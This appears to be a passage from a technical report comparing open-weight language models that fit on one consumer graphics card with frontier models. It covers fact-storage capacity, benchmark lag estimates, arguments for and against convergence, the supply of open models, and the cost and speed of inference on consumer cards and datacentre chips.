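Part of the increase came from longer training. The density formula assumes that the reference model trained on one trillion tokens. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion, so its measured density includes the benefit of the longer training. That benefit required extra computation and would become harder to repeat if spending levelled off. Xiao and colleagues also found that small models made by removing parameters from a larger model, or by training on its output, usually had lower density than the original.

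The trend cannot continue for long. If the number of parameters needed kept falling 12-fold a year, in five years a model with about 4 million parameters would match today's trillion-parameter models. Even at four bits of information per parameter, it could hold only 2 megabytes, too little for a large encyclopaedia. Reasoning skill might fit in very few parameters, but each unrelated fact takes up its own space.

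### How many facts fit in 40 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Details such as birth date, home city and university were random, so no model could guess them. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum amount of information it must have stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and one bit when it appeared 100 times.

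*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models on increasing amounts of data, made of strings of random tokens with no patterns to learn, until the models could store no more. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Most of the space in a 16-bit parameter therefore holds no retrievable data, which helps explain why quantisation works.

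These values depend on the task. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that learned random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. At two to four bits per parameter, a 40-billion-parameter model, the largest that fits on an RTX 5090, could hold 80 to 160 billion bits, or 10 to 20 GB. The table shows how this limit varies with conditions.

| What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Limit for 40 billion parameters |
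|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, 16-bit model | 3.5 | 17.5 GB |
| Facts presented 1,000 times | 2 | 10 GB |
| Facts presented 100 times | 1 | 5 GB |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 4 GB |
| Facts presented 1,000 times, then compressed to four bits | 0.7 | 3.5 GB |

The last row is closest to home use, since a 40-billion-parameter model fits on the card only at about four bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that eight-bit compression did not reduce a model's capacity to store facts, but four-bit compression cut it by about two thirds. On their figures, an eight-bit model with 22 billion parameters could store more facts on the card (5.5 GB) than a four-bit model with 40 billion (3.5 GB). But they tried only one compression method, and newer four-bit formats may lose less.

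Even 3.5 GB is a lot of knowledge, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 1.75 GB of facts (14 billion bits). Real models store much less than the limit because they also use their parameters for language and reasoning, and their training data are messy. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, models' capacity for facts presented 100 times fell 20-fold. Labelling the useful text with its source reduced that loss to twofold.

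*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested real models for the same limit, using 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of a model's size. Across 100 open-weight models, newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size, within measurement error. Even the upper end of the confidence interval was a quarter of the improvement Li would expect if the densing law applied to facts. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose mixture-of-experts models stored nearly as much per parameter as dense ones.

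Li removed any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This favours questions that large models answer better, so it may exaggerate the importance of size. The result for obscure facts is still plausible, because better training can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but the model cannot deduce an arbitrary date and has to store it.

Small models are therefore likely to remain behind large ones on rare facts, even if they catch up in reasoning. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that the largest models have 10 to 20 trillion parameters in 2026 and that 200 trillion will be possible in 2028. The 2026 estimate is 250 to 500 times the number of parameters that fit on an RTX 5090.

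Retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, removes much of this disadvantage. Li cites research in which retrieval succeeded on obscure facts that models had failed to memorise. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of plain text. That fits easily on a PC's storage drive, and only the passages the software selects take up video memory.

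Retrieved text takes up memory while the model uses it, about 1.8 GB for 2,000 tokens by Epoch AI's estimate of cache size. A dense model with 40 billion parameters performs 160 trillion operations to read those tokens, which takes an RTX 5090 at least 0.4 seconds.

Retrieval works best when a question makes clear what to search for. Someone who asks for a museum's founding year needs one passage, but a programmer with an unexplained fault may need a model that can identify an obscure cause without being given its name. A small model can search several times and read more, but this uses more tokens and takes longer.

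## How far models that fit on one consumer card trail the frontier

Retrieval can supply facts that a small model lacks, but a buyer also needs to know how the model's general ability compares with that of the best models. In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one consumer card trailed the best models of any size by roughly 6 to 12 months.

### How Epoch AI measured the lag

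Epoch AI limited model size based on the memory of Nvidia's best consumer card. It accepted open-weight models with up to 28 billion parameters while that card was the RTX 4090, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then looked for the strongest of these on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in February 2025, and in results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When a model had several scores, Epoch AI preferred those from Artificial Analysis, then its own, then the developer's, which tend to be slightly higher.

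It compared models on four measures. GPQA Diamond is the science exam described in the previous section, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of many subjects with up to ten options per question. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, including these two, so it is not independent of them. Visitors to LM Arena choose the better of two anonymous answers, and the site converts their votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess.

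For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models by release date and another to those of the best models of any size. The lag is the average gap between the lines, in months. Fitting curves that level off near 100% instead gave very similar results. The last two columns of the table show the highest scores in Epoch AI's data in August 2025.

| Measure | Average lag | Best small model | Best model of any size |
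|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | 74% | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | 82% | 87% |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months | 53 | 69 |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months | 1,382 | 1,461 |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Google's Gemma 2 27B overtook the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena a year later. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about 67 times as many as Gemma 2 27B.

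Small models had the longest lag on LM Arena but were catching up. In August 2025 the gap was 79 Elo points, which means voters would prefer the frontier model in about 61% of comparisons. Small models' ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. At those rates the gap would close in the first half of 2027. The two trends cannot both continue after that, because a small model that led the ranking would itself be the frontier.

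### Reasons to expect a longer lag in practice

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than measured. It also left out models that have to be stored partly in a PC's main memory and models compressed below about four bits. Including them would shorten the lag modestly.

Another warning is that the size limits assume conversations of only 8,000 tokens. Newer designs have largely removed this problem. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, according to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it. Each of these layers stores keys and values of 1,024 numbers per token. With eight-bit entries, a conversation of 262,144 tokens, the longest the model handles without special settings, needs this much memory:

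*2 × 16 × 1,024 × 1 × 262,144 = 8.6 billion bytes*

The four-bit parameters take another 14.6 GB and the overhead about 2 GB, so the total is roughly 25 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090. With the cache size Epoch AI assumed, the same conversation would need more than 230 GB.

Compression may lengthen the lag. Epoch AI assumed four-bit parameters when it calculated which models fit, but it used scores from leaderboards and developers, who usually test models at higher precision. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each halving of precision, from 16 to eight to four bits. On SuperGPQA, an exam covering 285 graduate subjects, Qwen3 14B fell from 54.5% to 49.0%. The best frontier score on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2.2 points a month between June 2023 and July 2025. If compression lowers scores on that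 test by five points too, the lag for the compressed models people run at home is about two months longer. NVIDIA reports smaller losses for its NVFP4 format, which would lengthen the lag less.

### Where the lag stands in late 2026

Epoch AI's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are far too large for a consumer card. In October 2025 the best open model trailed the frontier by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. From January 2026 the average was four months, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. Models that fit on one card must trail by at least as much on the same index, because the estimates already use the best open model of any size.

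Direct comparisons suggest that models that fit on one consumer card have stayed well under a year behind the frontier. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5's medium reasoning setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). GPT-5 was then eight months old, but it scores higher at its top setting, so the lag behind the frontier was longer than eight months.

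In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The best open models of the time scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

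Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a wait of about 18 months. Osman, whose company sells software for running models locally, called that forecast conservative. Within months, Qwen3.8 27B had almost matched GLM-5.2 on the August index. But that score is only weak evidence that Qwen3.8 27B can replace GLM-5.2 in daily work, and Osman named no test for judging the prediction.

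Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, so scores from different versions cannot be used to tell whether the lag has changed. The current version consists of nine tests, including office automation, work on a computer's command line and very hard physics problems. Qwen3.8 27B now scores 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. The median for open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters is 11. Alibaba has also released a successor to Qwen3.8 27B, Qwen4 35B A3B, whose parameters would take up about 19 GB at four bits.

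### Question sets and long tasks

Qwen published a comparison of its 27-billion-parameter model with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading Anthropic model from early 2026. Opus ran at its maximum setting. The table gives scores in percent and includes the previous Qwen model of the same size.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
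| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 83.9 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole software project | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| CoWorkBench | Long office tasks | 61.0 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

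The small model comes close to Opus 4.6 or beats it on most of these tests, which suggests a lag of about half a year. But CoWorkBench is Alibaba's own benchmark, and the company chose which results to publish. Alibaba also reports that the small model beats Opus 4.6 by 61.7% to 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. That comparison is unfair to Opus 4.6, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks and reran the other models but used Anthropic's original score for Opus 4.6.

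The small model trails furthest on Humanity's Last Exam, by 9.2 points. Many of the exam's questions require specialised knowledge, so this gap fits the evidence that small models store fewer rare facts.

Scores on question sets such as GPQA Diamond now show little of the progress between models. From Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8, the GPQA Diamond score rose by only 1.4 points, while the score on DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks, rose from 13.3% to 42.2%. These models still have much room to improve on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks, Qwen3.8 27B succeeded on the first attempt only 20.4% of the time.

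By August 2026, Opus 4.6 was also no longer at the frontier. Anthropic already offered Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, so a model that trails by half a year can be several releases behind.

Qwen3.8 27B also takes a long time per task, averaging 28.8 minutes on the current Artificial Analysis index when run on a hosted service. Across the index, it processed 77 input tokens for each output token, because a model working through a long task has to reprocess instructions, files and earlier results. A home user would have to wait for a single card to do all this work.

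### The share of everyday requests a local model can handle

Many requests do not need a frontier model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI estimated how many a model on the user's own hardware could answer. They collected just over a million queries: 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat dataset, 500,000 reasoning problems from NaturalReasoning, and about 38,500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

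The researchers ran more than 20 local models, generally using no more than 20 billion parameters per token, on eight kinds of hardware. These included a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory, workstation graphics cards and datacentre chips, but no GeForce card. They checked the models' responses to the exams and reasoning problems against known answers. For chat prompts, another AI model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3 235B, a large open model.

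The paper's headline result is that local models could answer 88.7% of the queries, counting a query as answered if any of the 20 or more models got it right. To match that figure, a user would need to know in advance which model to ask. Lucky guesses also raise the figure. On a question with ten options, 20 models guessing independently at random would produce at least one right answer 88% of the time. Real models do better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, but some of their correct answers to multiple-choice questions will still be lucky. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of NaturalReasoning queries that at least one local model answered correctly, 88.3% in one place and 63.0% in another.

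The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3%. It needs about 65 GB at four bits, too much for a consumer card, so it ran on the Mac. Qwen3 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, answered 69.5%. About 70% is therefore a better estimate than 88.7% for someone with one card and one model from 2025.

The best single model handled 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. Nearly half the chat prompts concerned writing, art and entertainment, where several answers can be equally good.

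The success rate of the best local model rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is probably exaggerated, because the model chosen for 2024 was Llama 3.1 8B, and Epoch AI's data include stronger models from that year that also fit on one card, such as Gemma 2 27B.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also divided accuracy by power use to measure what they call intelligence per watt. It improved 5.3-fold over the two years, and they attribute 3.1-fold to better models and 1.7-fold to better hardware. The 3.1-fold gain is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so better models can add at most another factor of 1.4 on these queries. The 1.7-fold gain corresponds to a fall in average power from about 290 to 170 watts as the comparison moved from a graphics card to a Mac, so it does not show that graphics cards became more efficient.

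These results cover only single questions with single answers, not longer conversations, work with tools, or chat prompts over 32,000 characters. In a follow-up, Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran several models on 245 tasks that required many steps. The only model small enough for a consumer card, Qwen3 30B, completed 6.4% of 165 general-assistant tasks on the Mac. They call this a sanity check, and models have improved since, but it shows that success on single questions was a poor predictor of success on longer work in 2025.

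### The argument that the gap will close

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models built or run on small budgets will approach the best ones, because each increase in computation brings a smaller improvement. They start from a measured relationship between training computation, *C*, and loss, which is the average error a model makes when predicting text:

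**loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)**

No amount of computation reduces the loss below 1.7, and every tenfold increase removes only about 30% of what remains above that floor. Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by 3.57 each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). At first the big spender pulls ahead. The difference in loss peaks after a time given by:

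**years to peak = ln[ln(h × a × s) ÷ ln(h × a)] ÷ (0.155 × ln s)**

Here *h*, *a* and *s* are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and spending. With these values, the gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the small developer can still improve a lot while the leader has almost reached the floor.

By the same formula, the peak would come after 4.1 years if hardware stopped improving. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.2-fold a year, the peak would come after more than ten years, assuming the leader could keep raising its spending for that long.

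In this model, the difference in loss shrinks but the time lag keeps growing. The small developer needs 9.7 years to reach the level the leader reached in five. Measuring how many months small models trail therefore cannot show whether the argument is right.

Home users don't train models, so the second version of the argument, about someone who spends a fixed amount per token on running a model, is more relevant to consumer cards. Based on falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model this person can afford grows ninefold a year, so the gap closes quickly. But that rate includes cheaper hardware and savings in datacentres, neither of which helps someone who already owns a card.

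Their evidence is also weaker for models of fixed size. On MMLU-Pro, the best hosted models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens rapidly narrowed their gap with the frontier. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow, though they call the data inconclusive.

Convergence would take longer on long tasks, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a series of steps that must all succeed. If a small model gets 90% of steps right and a frontier model gets 95%, the small model would complete 12% of 20-step tasks and the frontier model 36%. A small remaining difference in reliability can therefore matter a great deal to someone who wants a model to work unattended.

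The argument assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for models that learn new skills by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Developers now train reasoning models in these ways. The argument may also fail in competition, where a slight advantage can decide who wins.

### The argument that leaders stay ahead

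In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper computation and better algorithms. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching any given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the performance that any given budget can achieve, including the largest.

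A new ability therefore appears first at the companies that spend the most and reaches smaller developers and individuals later, when the leaders already have something better. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to grow as long as the leaders increase their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms secret. They cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 up to $100 million in 2023.

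They also say leaders would lose this advantage on any task with a performance ceiling, because others catch up. Recognising handwritten digits, for example, was essentially solved by the early 2000s, with accuracy above 99%, so better models bring almost no benefit there. Rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar effect. But in fields such as trading or law, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a slightly better model could remain worth much more.

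Both theories therefore predict that old abilities will spread and that scores on old tests will converge. They differ on whether people will keep finding valuable uses for the largest models' additional ability. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a smaller difference in loss usually means a smaller difference in usefulness, while Pilz and colleagues assume that better performance usually brings more value.

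A suitable test would use a new set of long tasks each year, chosen so that frontier models complete about half of them, and count how many the best model that fits on one consumer card completes on the same day. The gap should shrink from one set to the next if diminishing returns are letting small models catch up, and stay the same or grow if frontier models are keeping their advantage, even as small models master the older sets.

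The evidence for convergence is mixed. Small models have risen faster on LM Arena, which suggests convergence in the conversations that visitors have there. But the lag of open models of any size shows no sign of convergence, having grown from three to four months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that large open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, customers' willingness to keep paying more for closed models will be a good indicator of how much the remaining difference is worth.

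### The supply of open-weight models

Both the measured lag and the argument that models run at home will converge with the frontier depend on companies giving away models that are expensive to train. Pilz and colleagues note that releasing parameters lets others skip the cost of training, but the developer gives up control and cannot charge for use. If all releases stopped, existing models would still run, but they would fall another month behind the frontier with each month that passed.

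Alibaba's policy shows that this supply depends on business decisions. From January 2025 it released only its smaller models and withheld the largest, the Max line. In August 2026 it made the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max available for download, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced the strongest open model up to then. The downloadable version handles only text, and its licence places conditions on large businesses. The smaller Qwen3.8 27B comes with all its features under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

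American companies also release small models. Google offers Gemma 4 31B, and Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence on 10 August 2026. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* lists four benchmarks on which Alibaba tested both companies' models, and Qwen3.8 27B leads on all four. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scores 73.0%, compared with 51.7% for Muse Glimmer. Even the older Qwen3.6 27B beats Muse Glimmer on three of the four benchmarks.

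Such a limit is now politically possible. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which they consider a security risk. They want to exclude these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to strengthen American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Neither proposal would stop individuals from downloading Qwen, but restrictions could make the American market less attractive to Chinese developers, and support for American open models could give home users a better alternative.

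Safety concerns could also reduce the supply of openly released models. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to appear first in the largest models and then spread, and they suggest that governments may have to intervene in the spread of the most dangerous ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that rules based on the amount of training computation may not be enough, because smaller models will eventually reach the same abilities. To prevent this, a government might restrict the release of model parameters. Models that fit on one consumer card would then fall further behind the frontier, even if their developers knew how to improve them.

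## Measured speed and cost of consumer cards and datacentre chips

An open-weight model's speed and cost per token depend on the hardware and on how many people share it. A hosted service spreads the cost of a chip among many simultaneous users, while a home user usually has a card to themselves. Sharing can affect the cost per token more than the choice of chip does.

### Why a shared chip produces cheaper tokens

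A chip takes equally long to read a dense model's parameters whether it then uses each one for one request or for a hundred. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time a single chip needs to produce one token for every request in a batch:

**time per token = the longer of (parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP/s)**

The first term is the time for reading memory and the second is the time for arithmetic. A chip can do both at once, so only the longer one counts. The two are equal at this batch size:

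**B = (FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth) × (bytes per parameter ÷ 2)**

In this simple case, adding requests up to B slows nobody down, and the cost per token falls in proportion. Beyond B, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

Model size cancels out of the formula. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion FP8 operations per second and reads 3.3 TB per second, so B is about 300 at one byte per parameter. B is about 250 for an RTX 5090 using FP4 arithmetic and 0.54 bytes per parameter. The table shows the results for a dense model with 30 billion parameters. Its costs are based on Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour for the H100 and an assumed 20 cents an hour for the consumer card, roughly the hourly cost of a $2,000 card and its electricity over three years of constant use.

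| | Batch size | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 110 | 110 | $5.05 |
| H100 | 303 | 110 | 33,300 | $0.017 |
| RTX 5090 | 1 | 110 | 110 | $0.50 |
| RTX 5090 | 252 | 110 | 27,900 | $0.002 |

The consumer card costs a tenth as much per hour as the H100, but with one user it costs 30 times as much per token as an H100 serving 252 users at once. If the card could also serve 252 users, its cost per token would be the lowest in the table.

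B has grown because arithmetic speed has risen faster than memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion dense FP4 operations and 8 TB per second, which also gives a B of about 300. For the newer Rubin GPU, with 35,000 trillion operations and the lowered bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second, B is about 490. Each generation can therefore serve more people at once, but one person uses a smaller share of the chip.

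### What limits a batch in practice

Real services rarely reach B, mainly because of the cache, the speed that users expect and the mixture-of-experts design.

Every request has its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the time spent reading cache for each token. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the chips must read 36 GB of cache for each new token. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters. At H100 prices, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek-V3, whose cache is a sixth as large per token, avoids most of this cost.

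The cache also has to fit in memory. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A B300 server had room to cache 43 million tokens and a B200 server 22 million, although the B300 has only about 50% more memory. The parameters take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory was free for caches.

The need for fast responses also limits batch size. A provider can speed up a large model by splitting each layer across several chips, which read their shares of the parameters in parallel. But the chips must combine their results about four times per layer. Erdil puts the fixed delay at 6.8 microseconds for each exchange and about 4 microseconds for starting each calculation. In a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which caps the speed at about 290 tokens per second,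 even without counting the time to read parameters. The exchanges also carry more data as the batch grows, so a provider that wants high speed has to keep the batch small.

SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* show how large these delays are. Eight B200 chips together read 64 TB per second, and GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, requires reading about 42 GB per token in eight-bit form, so bandwidth alone would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. TileRT, software that avoids most of the starting delays by keeping one continuous program running on the chips, reached 340 tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens. The best conventional software reached 114 at the same precision. A single consumer card doesn't exchange data with other chips, so one person using it should get closer to the bandwidth limit.

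Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. If a model uses one in *s* of its experts for each token, and tokens choose experts independently, the share of experts that a batch of *b* requests needs is:

**share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b**

If one expert in 16 is active, the chip reads 6% of the experts for one request, 40% for eight and 87% for 32. Batching the first few requests therefore saves little reading. Even when the chip reads every expert, each one processes only a sixteenth of the batch, so keeping the arithmetic units busy takes about 16 times as many requests as it would with a dense model.

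Erdil combined these limits in a model of H100 servers and calculated which set-up a provider would choose if customers valued speed highly. The last column shows the batch size divided by the number of chips.

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch size | Requests per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 7 |
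| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 5 |

All three set-ups would still produce tokens more cheaply than an H100 running a much smaller model for a single user, but the savings would be much smaller than in the first table. Erdil's theoretical model covers a chip from 2022. It matched providers' 2024 prices and speeds reasonably well, although Erdil adjusted the assumed value of speed to fit them.

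### What Epoch AI's index adds to FLOP/s

Two chips with equal FLOP/s can serve very different numbers of people. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduces Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for this by combining memory, links and FLOP/s. The index rates each chip as a multiple or fraction of Nvidia's GB300, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

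Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while eight-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of arithmetic became about 1.8 times as useful for agents.

Faster links between GPUs account for some of the largest differences between systems. The investment firm Wing, in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), cites SemiAnalysis measurements of the B200 running DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens per second in a server with eight GPUs and 4,130 in a rack that links 72, although the chips were identical and had the same FLOP/s.

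Artificial Analysis measures the same effect with real coding sessions. Its AA-AgentPerf test counts how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while giving each agent its tokens fast enough. NVIDIA reports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on GB300 racks as on the older H200. A GB300 has about 7.5 times the H200's peak arithmetic speed, even when its four-bit operations are compared with the H200's eight-bit operations, and it draws more power.

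*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin racks deliver up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agent work, although Rubin has only 2.3 times the dense FP4 arithmetic. NVIDIA made the measurement itself, and "up to" refers to the most favourable point. Results like this depend heavily on the speed chosen for the comparison. An older system's throughput falls sharply as it approaches its maximum speed, so a comparison near that speed produces a very large ratio.

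Better links between chips do not help a single consumer card. If they continue to drive progress in datacentres, hosted services could keep getting cheaper through the 2030s even if each chip's FLOP/s stopped increasing.

### Current measurements of large open models

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), a public benchmark that tests open models on accelerators from several manufacturers and updates the results continuously. Its AgentX test replays real coding sessions, in which each request repeats a long history and adds a little.

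The table shows the cost of running GLM 5.2 or 5.3, which both have 744 billion parameters. The results at 50 tokens per second come from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* and the others from SemiAnalysis' direct comparison of two racks. The B200 cost is calculated from the percentages given for the other chips.

| Tokens per second for each user | Chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
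| 50 | B200 (eight-bit) | $0.036 |
| 50 | AMD MI355X | $0.023 |
| 50 | B300 | $0.018 |
| 187 | GB200 rack | $0.05 |
| 187 | GB300 rack | $0.08 |
| 240 | GB200 rack | $0.10 |
| 240 | GB300 rack | $0.13 |

These costs are low partly because the token count evidently includes input tokens, most of which the system reads from its cache instead of recomputing. In AgentX runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found a median of 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens per request, a ratio of about 213 to one. If GLM requests had the same proportions, the B300's $0.018 per million tokens would be nearly $4 per million output tokens. That would include the cost of processing the input, but not a provider's profit.

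The newer GB300 costs more than the GB200 at both of the higher speeds, probably because of software, which can matter more than a generation of hardware. According to Wing, AMD's MI355X served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. Any ranking of chips from these tests may be out of date within months.

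Counting only output tokens gives a better comparison with a home card. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports output for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The table shows each chip's total output tokens per second in July 2026 at two speeds per user, with the results for 100 tokens per second on the right. The brackets show how many users each chip can serve at that speed.

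| Chip | 75 tokens per second for each user | 100 tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 255 (3.4) | 117 (1.2) |
| B300 | 247 (3.3) | 193 (1.9) |
| MI355X | 91 (1.2) | 57 (0.6) |

At these speeds, each user shares a datacentre chip with only one or two others, and at 100 tokens per second each MI355X user occupies almost two chips. This agrees with Erdil's estimate of about five requests per chip for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier and smaller model. Only customers who accept slower answers get the large savings from batching.

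A test of NVIDIA's Rubin rack by the industry group MLCommons covers a wider range. Nexithon Technologies reports that the system produced 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. The larger load yielded 61 times as many tokens, but users waited longer for a response to begin. Nine in ten requests received their first token within 9.2 seconds at the larger load, compared with 0.2 seconds at the smaller one.

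### Running a frontier-scale model at home

GLM 5.3 is one of the smaller leading open models, but at 0.54 bytes per parameter it still takes up 402 GB. If it has the same design as GLM-5, it uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so the hardware has to read about 21 GB of four-bit data per token. A home user could store the model across several graphics cards, in the main memory of a PC with one card, or in a machine whose processor and graphics share one large memory.

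Independent tests of such machines lag behind those of datacentres. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists its benchmark for desktop systems as "coming late 2026". The figures below are therefore calculated from bandwidth and arithmetic speed, and are upper limits. The third column is for a prompt of 88,000 tokens, the median in the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs.

| Set-up | Writing limit, tokens per second | Shortest time to read the prompt |
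|---|---|---|
| 14 RTX 5090 cards, working in turn | 85 | 17 seconds |
| One RTX 5090 with the rest in main memory | 3 | 1 minute |
| Mac Studio with 512 GB of shared memory | 39 | 4 minutes |

Fourteen cards provide just enough memory, with about 16 GB left over for the cache. In the simplest arrangement, each card holds a group of layers and each token passes through the cards in order, so the writing speed is that of a single card. Several cards could work on different parts of a long prompt at once, which would cut the reading time. Together, the fourteen cards could draw up to 8 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary household socket supplies.

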